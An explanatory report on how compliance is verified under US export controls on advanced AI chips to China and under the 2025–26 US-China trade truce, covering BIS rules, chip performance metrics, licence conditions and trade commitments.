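# Verification and Compliance in US-China Arrangements on Advanced Chip Exports

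## What is controlled, what is agreed, and who must comply

The United States requires exporters to get a government licence before shipping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it applies the same requirement to many chips made in foreign factories. It introduced these controls in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. China never agreed to them. In autumn 2025, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce in the wider trade war, and each government suspended some of its export restrictions. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027. A company can break the American chip rules without either government breaking the truce, so any assessment of compliance must first identify whose obligation is at issue.

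### The rules and the agency that runs them

Most of the chips concerned are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for computer graphics and games. Training and running an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices of numbers. GPUs became the standard hardware for AI because they perform many of those multiplications in parallel (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). NVIDIA, a Californian company, dominates the market. Its American rival AMD has narrowed the gap but has done little to weaken NVIDIA's dominance.

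The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls, decides on licences and investigates breaches. Its original purpose was military. China had mobilised "vast resources" to modernise its armed forces, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), partly through military-civil fusion, a strategy of putting civilian technology to military use. The purpose has since widened. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind the most advanced AI models, including civilian ones. Keeping chips from the Chinese army requires finding out who uses them, and limiting China's total computing power also requires counting them.

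The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers, which it exercises through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules determine which goods need a licence, depending on their destination, user and use. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company that lawfully imports a controlled chip may therefore still need BIS's permission under American law to sell it to another company.

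A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, often with conditions. BIS decides applications under one of two main policies. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is strong reason to approve, and under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits. Advanced AI chips for China faced a presumption of denial until January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to NVIDIA's H200 and comparable chips.

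Whether an exporter needs a licence depends partly on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 consists of those under a US arms embargo. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) counted 22 countries in the group in 2023. China is one of them, and for this purpose China includes Hong Kong. BIS lists Macau separately but generally treats it the same way for AI chips.

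Licence requirements also depend on the recipient. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, and in October 2023 it added two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that chip factories abroad then needed a BIS licence to supply these entities with chips that those developers had designed. Under a headquarters test in force since 17 November 2023 and restated in guidance by BIS (2026), a company needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, so the requirement covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

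NVIDIA designs its chips but relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them, so a rule limited to goods leaving American ports would miss much of the trade. BIS therefore uses foreign direct product rules, under which it claims authority over certain foreign goods that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. A typical rule applies only when a product meets two tests, one for what the item is and how it was made, and one for which countries are involved. For advanced computing chips, the country test now covers the whole world. Few advanced chips fall outside the rule, because leading chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software.

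A year after the first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) expanded the controls with new parameters for restricted chips and the headquarters test. In December 2024, BIS (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and added further foreign direct product rules. In January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not repeal most of it until 19 November 2026. Because the rule had absorbed some older requirements, companies were unsure in the meantime which of those still applied.

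### How BIS measures a chip

BIS needs a number that separates restricted chips from the rest, and the main one is total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Manufacturers' data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, one can multiply the data sheet's speed by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip usually runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by bit length cancels that difference. If the result still differs between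 bit lengths, the highest counts.

NVIDIA and AMD also advertise speeds "with sparsity", which are double the dense speeds because the chip skips zeros in data where at least half the values are zero. BIS counts only the dense speed. For the H200, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which a footnote in the original data sheet from NVIDIA (2023) marks as a sparse figure. The dense speed is therefore 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit speed gives the same TPP. Using the sparse figure by mistake would give 31,664 and place the H200 well above the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set for case-by-case review.

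AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as eligible alongside the H200, is below that ceiling by less than half of one per cent. AMD lists its dense 8-bit speed as 2,614.9 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,919. For its newer Blackwell chips, NVIDIA publishes figures for boards of eight. The B200 board performs 72,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 9,000 trillion per chip, which gives each chip a TPP of 36,000.

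| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 8 | 20,919 |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 |
| NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (preliminary figures) | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 |

The B300 shows why the choice of bit length matters. It scores 36,000 at 8 bits, no more than the B200, but NVIDIA made it faster at 4 bits, and the export controls use the 4-bit result.

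All five chips are far above 4,800, the TPP at which a data-centre chip needs a licence for China whatever its size. Chips with a lower TPP can also need one, because from 1,600 upwards BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could assemble the same power from many small, efficient chips. Because TPP does not measure memory, the case-by-case policy also limits memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between processor and memory, to 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second and the MI325X's is 6,000.

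As chips improve, the gap between a fixed performance ceiling and the best chips grows. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the dense 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, and Rubin's preliminary TPP is almost nine times the H200's. They also estimated that the January 2026 policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The H200 counts as uncontrolled in the smaller ratio, but Chinese companies can still buy it only if BIS grants a licence.

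Total processing performance (TPP) is convenient for checking compliance because an official can calculate it from a chip's published specifications. Officials can use it to classify a chip, but not to determine where the chip went.

### American law and a political truce

BIS wrote the chip limits and can loosen or tighten them without Beijing's consent. The truce, by contrast, consists of political promises that the two governments announced in separate national statements, and no published text makes the chip limits a mutual obligation. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Trump agreed to lower tariffs in return for Chinese action on fentanyl ingredients, soybean purchases and a pause in controls on rare earths, a group of metals that chip and car makers need.

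The truce did cover some American export controls. The most important was the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the restrictions on listed firms to companies in which they own a stake of 50 percent or more. Washington suspended the rule by amending its own regulations, through BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). Each government therefore carries out its export-control promises by changing domestic law, and can change it back.

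The chip limits stayed outside the truce. In November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) presented the rule as protection for existing restrictions, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted it, and did not suggest that China had any part in it. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", yet the truce stayed in force. Although the limits are legally separate from the truce, the two are still politically linked. Ganglani took the timing as a sign of how easily the two countries could return to a trade war.

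### Three layers of compliance

There are therefore three sets of promises or duties to check: those of firms under US law, those of Chinese buyers under the terms of a licence, and those of the two governments under the truce. Four terms apply to all three. Verification means establishing whether a particular statement is true, for instance that 500 chips are in the data centre the exporter named. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information, such as shipping records, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. Enforcement is what an authority does about a breach it has found. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow. A Chinese company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia has not necessarily diverted it, because the chip may be where its owner said it would be.

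Under US law, companies do most of the daily checking. Exporters classify their own products and screen their customers, while BIS reviews licence applications, conducts inspections and investigates. BIS sometimes shifts the burden of proof to support this system. In its 2025 due diligence rule, meant to help chip factories spot transactions at risk of diversion, BIS told them to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence. An approved designer can rebut the presumption by attesting to the chip's performance. The presumption can also be rebutted if the factory or an approved packaging company confirms that the chip's transistor count is low enough. A customer's word alone is not enough. BIS can fine violators or cut them off from American exports, and the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate offences. The Entity List is often the strongest measure Washington can use against a foreign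 reseller with no staff or assets in the United States.

In licensed sales to China, the exporter makes promises that the buyer has to keep. The exporter certifies to BIS that the chips are not for military use and passes on the buyer's account of its know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, the steps the buyer takes to identify its own customers and their owners. A laboratory in the United States tests samples from each shipment before it leaves. After that, BIS undertakes to "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by methods it considers appropriate, but American officials have no powers of their own in China and depend on its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) for access. The January 2026 rule contains no special penalty for a buyer that breaks its undertakings, but BIS can refuse the next licence, put the buyer on the Entity List, or pursue the American exporter if the certification was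 false.

The two governments have no joint inspectorate or arbitrator. Each judges the other's conduct from its own evidence, raises complaints in the regular trade talks that the truce set up, and punishes by restoring the measures it had suspended. Both sides take that threat seriously. China began requiring licences for several rare-earth exports in April 2025, and within months shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

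## The trade truce and how its promises are judged

Trump and Xi settled the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, on terms their negotiators had worked out in Kuala Lumpur. The two governments then published separate summaries and no joint text. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* called the early summaries "generally consistent", but they differ enough on several points that the two governments could judge the same conduct differently. When asked that November for a signing date and the terms on soybeans, MOFCOM (2025) only referred back to its earlier statement.

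### What each government announced

The American summary is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The Chinese summary is a set of spokesperson's remarks that MOFCOM published after the Busan meeting.

| Subject | White House | MOFCOM |
|---|---|---|
| US tariffs | Cut the "fentanyl tariffs" by 10 percentage points; keep the higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 | Remove the 10 per cent "fentanyl tariffs"; suspend the 24 per cent reciprocal tariffs for another year |
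| Chinese tariffs | Suspend all retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | Make "corresponding adjustments" |
| Soybeans | Buy at least 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028 | Expand farm trade; no figures |
| Fentanyl precursors | Stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control others worldwide | Cooperate against drugs; no details |
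| Chinese mineral controls | Suspend the controls of 9 October 2025; issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspend the measures of 9 October for one year |
| Affiliates Rule | Suspend for one year from 10 November 2025 | Suspend for one year |
| Shipping | Suspend US measures against China's shipping industry for one year; China removes its retaliation | Each side suspends its measures for one year |
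| Advanced AI chips | No commitment | No commitment |

Trump had imposed the fentanyl tariffs to press China over the chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Washington halved the tariffs to 10 per cent, as the law firm Wiley explained in *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025), although MOFCOM's wording could give the impression that they disappeared.

The two governments' versions also differ on China's own tariffs. Beijing suspended an additional tariff of 24 per cent on American goods but kept another of 10 per cent, which matches the 10 per cent reciprocal tariff that Washington kept. The remaining Chinese tariff is a breach if the White House's version, which covers "all" retaliatory tariffs since March 2025, is read literally, but it is a corresponding adjustment under MOFCOM's version.

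The two accounts differ most on minerals. The White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls, and that general licences would in effect remove everything China had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM did not mention general licences and promised only to suspend the October 2025 measures, which would have covered foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths. The older licensing requirement of April 2025 stayed in force for seven elements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the high-performance magnets in electric vehicles and missiles. If an American magnet buyer waits months for a dysprosium licence, Washington can treat the delay as a broken promise even though Beijing considers it ordinary regulation.

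The promises also last for different periods. China's soybean purchases run to the end of 2028, according to the White House, while the suspensions on both sides were for one year. Washington could therefore expect China to keep buying after the measures China received in return had lapsed. MOFCOM gave neither an end date nor a tonnage for farm purchases.

Neither government listed any commitment on AI chips. The White House mentioned semiconductors in two Chinese commitments, to end investigations of American chip companies and to let Nexperia, a maker of older types of chip, resume exports from its Chinese factories. MOFCOM referred only to "individual cases involving relevant enterprises". The only American export control in either summary is the Affiliates Rule.

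### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

BIS announced the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. Its 50 per cent threshold covers indirect as well as direct ownership, and BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners. If two listed companies each own 25 per cent of an unlisted company, an exporter needs a licence to supply it. The exporter therefore has to check who owns its customer, and who owns those owners, as well as whether the customer itself is listed.

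MOFCOM presented the suspension as reciprocal, with the US pausing the rule for a year and China pausing its controls of 9 October 2025 for the same period. BIS suspended the rule through a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice removed the rule's provisions from the EAR on 10 November 2025 and scheduled their return for 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. BIS estimated that the pause would spare companies 245 licence applications. The commercial effect may be larger than that figure suggests, because some exporters drop a customer rather than apply. Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025) reports that MOFCOM welcomed the pause as an important step and said the two countries would discuss what should follow it.

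The rule's suspension was originally due to end on 9 November 2026. That day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a second notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which took effect immediately and extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension and did not mention China or the truce.

Suspending the Affiliates Rule has less effect on advanced AI chips than on the many less advanced goods that unlisted Chinese firms can buy freely without the rule. The headquarters test already requires a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, listed or not.

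### The commitments of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments again published separate accounts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". ABC News' *Fulfilling earlier US-China agreements is a work in progress* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes this as a framework for keeping disagreements from escalating. The framework requires no particular act from either side, so an observer could hardly prove a breach even if relations worsened.

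The leaders also created a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade. The Board of Trade is to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods", which excludes advanced chips. According to the White House, China would buy at least $17 billion a year of American farm products in 2026, 2027 and 2028, on top of the soybeans, and had approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. China would also "address" American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, but the White House set no volume or deadline.

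MOFCOM called the outcomes preliminary and gave no purchase figures. It said the United States would guarantee supplies of engines and parts along with the aircraft purchases, a condition the White House had left out. If Washington restricted those parts, Beijing could argue that it no longer had to buy the planes. MOFCOM's statement did not mention rare earths, but a few days later a ministry official included rare-earth export controls among the subjects of preliminary consensus, according to Yicai's *China, US Make Progress on Tariffs, Agricultural Trade, Other Key Issues*.

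### The extension to 10 January 2027

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, after meeting Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that it would continue for two more months. MOFCOM said the extension was partly meant to let both sides "take stock of and assess the implementation" of the Kuala Lumpur arrangements, according to Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026). Neither government has published criteria for that assessment.

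In the same round of talks, the two sides agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. For around 90 per cent of the products, the rate would fall to the most-favoured-nation level, the standard rate a country charges its trading partners. Both governments would start at the same time, once each had completed its domestic procedures, so neither would have to risk moving first. By 10 November they had not finalised the plan, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a Reuters report.

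The September announcement did not change any law. Each government had to prolong its own measures separately, and they did so in early November.

| Measure | Government | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Suspension of measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | United States | 9 January 2027 |
| Exemption of 178 categories of Chinese goods from certain tariffs | United States | 9 January 2027 |
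| Suspension of the 24 per cent additional tariff | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth and related controls | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Suspension of measures against 16 US entities on the export control list and 11 firms on the "unreliable entities" list | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Suspension of special port fees on US-linked ships | China | 10 January 2027 |
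| Suspension of the near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |

The last date differs because the gallium suspension was always due to end later. 王 (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items*, gives its original end as 27 November 2026, and Beijing extended it by the same two months. If the truce lapsed on 10 January, the gallium suspension would continue for another 17 days unless China withdrew it early.

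Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November without changing any tariffs, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that the leaders might negotiate up to the January deadline.

### What counts as compliance, and who can check it

Outsiders can most easily check promises to change a tariff or suspend a regulation, because governments publish such changes, as in the BIS notice and the announcements of China's tariff commission. Judged by these documents, both governments had kept the main suspensions in force as of November 2026. The two governments can still dispute whether a new measure undoes an old promise.

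American tariffs are the clearest case. The US Supreme Court struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs, which voided those on China, as China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* explains. Washington now intends to replace them under Section 301, the part of US trade law that permits tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The White House's 2025 summary contains nothing about replacements. MOFCOM has said it hopes American tariffs will stay within the Kuala Lumpur levels "regardless of the reason", in Yicai's paraphrase. It thus treats the truce as a ceiling on total tariffs, whatever their legal basis. When China extended its own tariff suspension in November, its tariff commission noted the American plans and warned that it would adjust its countermeasures as appropriate.

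The soybean commitment is measured in tonnes. Customs services in both countries record shipments, and the US Department of Agriculture also collects reports of export sales, so neither government depends on the other's word. The promise to "purchase" leaves some ambiguity, because a cargo that a Chinese buyer orders in December may not arrive until February, and the White House did not specify which date counts. Bessent said in September 2026 that Beijing was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He was judging the pace of buying, since three months of the year remained.

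He was less satisfied with the separate $17 billion pledge, on which he said China was lagging. The target for 2026 is uncertain because the White House described it as "prorated" but gave no starting date. If the pledge runs from the fact sheet's release on 17 May, China would owe about $10.7 billion by the end of the year. A later start would lower the figure.

The longer-term forecast also suggests a shortfall. Luke Lindberg, a senior official at the Department of Agriculture, valued the soybean and other farm pledges together at about $30 billion a year. His department forecast Chinese imports of only $21.5 billion for the 12 months from October 2026. Lindberg's total implies that the soybeans are worth roughly $13 billion. If China bought all of them, the forecast would leave about $8.5 billion for other farm goods, half of what the White House announced for those goods. The pledge follows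 calendar years, so the periods do not match exactly, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference.

The two governments could cite accurate figures and still reach opposite verdicts on China's farm purchases, depending on which year they use as a baseline. American farm exports to China fell by 65.7 per cent in 2025 to $8.4 billion, according to Reuters' *China to buy at least $17 billion in US agricultural products annually* (2026). That implies exports of about $24.5 billion in 2024. Purchases of $21.5 billion would therefore be more than double the 2025 level but below the level in 2024, the year before the trade war resumed.

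Aircraft orders are easier to count, since Boeing and its customers know what they have signed. Four months after the May summit, the 200 orders had not appeared. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said he was confident they would come and that Chinese airlines would announce them on their own schedule. But the White House had announced that China "approved" a purchase, which Beijing can do long before an airline signs a contract.

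A government can take the formal step it promised without trade resuming, as happened with beef. China renewed the registrations of more than 400 American beef plants, as the White House had announced. In September, ABC News quoted Joe Schuele of the US Meat Export Federation as saying that negotiators were still working on technical problems so that shipments could clear Chinese ports. Counting registered plants would therefore show full compliance, even though exporters with beef held up at port would see little.

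Rare earths are much harder to judge from outside. Customs records show how many tonnes left China, but not how many applications are waiting or why MOFCOM refused or delayed one. A fall in exports could come from slow licensing or weak demand. Companies know about their own applications, but only the ministry can see them all. ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials have complained that deliveries were falling short. Neither government published a target for volume or processing time, so there is no agreed figure to test the complaint against.

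China can keep its promise to suspend an export ban and still refuse a particular sale. In April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities. The ban is now suspended, but exporters must still apply to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which grants licences to those that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

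On fentanyl, an outsider can check whether China has issued rules against shipping the designated chemicals to North America. It is harder to check whether the flow has stopped. Chinese authorities hold the records of chemical exports, while American agencies hold data on drug seizures and overdose deaths. A drop in seizures may mean that traffickers are sending less or hiding it better, and they can route chemicals through other countries. The complaints from American officials that ChinaTechNews reported in September were about farm goods and rare earths, not fentanyl precursors.

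Each side has presented itself as compliant. MOFCOM described its November extensions as steps to carry out what the leaders had agreed. In the state-run Global Times article *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Bessent said further progress on the Busan arrangement depended on concrete results, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends China Tariff Exclusions as Bessent Seeks Busan Results* (2026).

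Chip controls play little part in how the truce's promises are judged. Analysts cited in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) observed that the September talks had not addressed the core dispute over American semiconductor controls.

### The Phase One precedent

In January 2020, the two countries had signed a more formal agreement, the Phase One trade deal, which the White House called "fully-enforceable". Unlike the truce, it was a single signed text with a chapter on disputes, and it specified that China's purchases would be measured using both countries' official trade data.

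A government with a complaint would first take it to designated officials on the other side. If they failed to resolve it, the complaint would go to deputy ministers and then to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice-premier. There was no arbitration panel. If the talks failed, the complaining government could suspend one of its own obligations or impose a proportionate remedy, such as a tariff. The other government had agreed not to retaliate if the complainant had acted in good faith. If it believed the complainant had acted in bad faith, its remedy was to withdraw from the agreement. Each government therefore decided for itself whether the other had complied, though it had to explain its complaint and negotiate before acting.

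China had promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, an economist then at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that it bought less than 60 per cent of the total it had committed to and none of the extra $200 billion. Not all of the shortfall reflects Chinese reluctance, because the pandemic hurt some exports, particularly travel, and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX held back aircraft sales. Although the data left little doubt about the size of the shortfall, Washington imposed no penalty under the dispute chapter.

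The truce has regular talks but no comparable published procedure. Neither government's summary specifies whose figures would determine whether China has met the $17 billion farm target, or how long Washington must negotiate before it retaliates if China misses it.

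## Conditions on licensed chip sales to China

The conditions on licensed chip sales are much more precise than the promises in the truce, but the United States wrote them alone. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that NVIDIA could ship the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. American officials can check some of the conditions while the chips are still in the United States. Others concern what a Chinese company does with the chips afterwards, and for those BIS relies mainly on what the exporter and the buyer tell it.

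### Which sales qualify

A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the January rule. BIS counts the bandwidth to all of a chip's memory, so a designer cannot lower the figure by moving memory out of the chip's package.

Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. BIS still presumes it will refuse a shipment straight from Taiwan to China, or a sale to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore. The same presumption covers resale within China, so a buyer that no longer needs its H200s is unlikely to get permission to resell them.

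### What the exporter certifies

The exporter applies through BIS's online filing system and either attaches nine certifications or promises to file them before the chips leave. If it does neither, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, adding a total of 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate almost certainly excludes the work of gathering the evidence.

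The exporter must certify that a sale to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, including orders for its other advanced chips, and that chip factories will not divert capacity from American users to make chips for China. BIS could ask for order books and factory contracts before it grants a licence, but these documents might not establish whether the certification is true, because that depends on what would have happened without the sale. If TSMC makes 10,000 H200s for China, BIS has to judge whether an American customer would have wanted that production time for something else.

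For each chip model, the total computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. The US total covers shipments from the model's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. Because both totals count the same model, the cap amounts to one chip exported for every two shipped to US customers. A company that has shipped 200,000 chips to US customers, for example, may export up to 100,000. If it then ships another 40,000 to US customers, the ceiling rises to 120,000 and it can apply to export 20,000 more.

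The cap is looser than it may sound because past American shipments always count. It never falls, even after American data centres have replaced the chips with newer ones. Each model also has its own cap, so exports of the H200 do not use up the allowance for AMD's MI325X. But the cap is zero for a model that nobody in the United States has bought, which rules out chips made only for China, such as those NVIDIA and AMD designed in response to the earlier controls.

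The exporter also confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List may take part in the transaction or use the chips remotely. BIS and the other agencies that review applications can compare the names with their own lists before export, but they cannot use the names to predict what a data centre will be running a year later.

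### What the buyer promises

The rest of the evidence comes from the Chinese buyer and reaches BIS through the exporter. The buyer describes its know-your-customer procedures and its physical security. If it rents out computing power, it also lists the remote users it expects to serve that are based in, or have an ultimate parent company based in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. BIS can screen the list before export, but a cloud company's customers change constantly, and the January rule contains no timetable for updating the list. A Chinese firm that rents through a shell company in another country would appear on the list only if the buyer found out who owned the shell company.

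A buyer that rents out its chips also may not give military or listed users remote access to algorithms trained on them, or transfer model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to users whom the exporter has not disclosed to BIS. Read literally, the second restriction would stop Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and publishes the weights of many of its models, from publishing any model it had trained on a licensed H200. BIS would struggle to prove a breach, because it cannot tell from published weights which chips a company used.

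### What the laboratory can confirm

The independent laboratory tests samples from each shipment and measures TPP, memory bandwidth, the capacity of the memory in the chip's package, and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other devices). None of the four may exceed the figure in the application. BIS announced that the tests would verify "performance and security", but all four measurements listed in the rule concern performance.

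The exporter chooses the laboratory, which creates a conflict of interest. BIS tries to limit this by requiring the laboratory to be headquartered in the United States, have no Chinese parent, and earn nothing from the sale beyond its testing fee. BIS can also disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

The laboratory picks the samples itself, but BIS does not set a minimum number of samples. If an exporter replaced a whole batch with a more powerful model, testing a single chip would reveal the substitution. A few forbidden chips in a large batch would be harder to find. If 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 were forbidden, a random sample of 50 would include at least one only about 40 per cent of the time.

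The laboratory's work ends when the chips leave the country, so it can confirm that a crate contains H200s but not that the crate reached the buyer's data centre or that the people using the chips are the ones on the list.

| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | Who could check it | Before or after export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Exporter and laboratory | BIS, from test results and published specifications | Before |
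| No harm to American supply | Exporter | BIS, from order books and factory contracts | Before, though later delays could expose a false claim |
| 50 per cent cap | Exporter | BIS, from sales and customs records | Before |
| No military or listed users | Exporter, relying on the buyer | BIS and other agencies | Names before, actual use only after |
| KYC procedures | Buyer, through the exporter | BIS | Written procedures before, practice only after |
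| Remote users | Buyer, through the exporter | BIS, from the list and any usage records the buyer shares | Names before, actual use only after |
| Limits on model weights | Buyer, through the exporter | BIS, from the buyer's own records | After |
| Physical security | Buyer, through the exporter | BIS, from the description or a site visit | Description before, practice only after |

BIS has not committed to a specific number or schedule of checks on the certifications. It could check them from Washington using company registers, shipping data or intelligence, but it needs MOFCOM's cooperation to visit Chinese buyers.

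### The 25 per cent charge

Trump allowed the H200 sales on condition that the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The January rule does not mention this payment. The government collects it through a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but NVIDIA has to import the chips into the United States before exporting them to China, because BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and the laboratory must test the chips inside US customs territory. The tariff applies when the chips arrive. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes this detour as a way for the government to collect its money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct charge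 on sales to China would have been open to legal challenge.

A tariff differs slightly from a share of sales because customs officers generally charge it on the value of goods at import. At a rate of 25 per cent, NVIDIA would owe $5,000 on a chip it declared at $20,000. If the Chinese customer later paid $25,000 for that chip, the government would have received 20 per cent of the final price.

The charge is probably the easiest part of the arrangement to enforce, since customs officers can hold the chips until the importer pays. Routing the chips through the United States also lets officers count them when they enter and when they leave. But the charge means that the government earns money only when BIS approves a sale.

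### The licences BIS granted

Outsiders can rarely see how BIS applies its conditions because licence applications are normally confidential. The Export Control Reform Act allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee used that power in November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026.

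The BIS tables that the committee published are dated 11 May 2026 and mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The tables are evidence of what BIS had allowed by that date, but not of how many chips later reached China.

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Chips approved | Alleged military company, according to the committee |
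|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 150,000 | Not named as one |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Yes |
| DiDi | 75,000 | Not named as one |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 | Not named as one |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | Yes |

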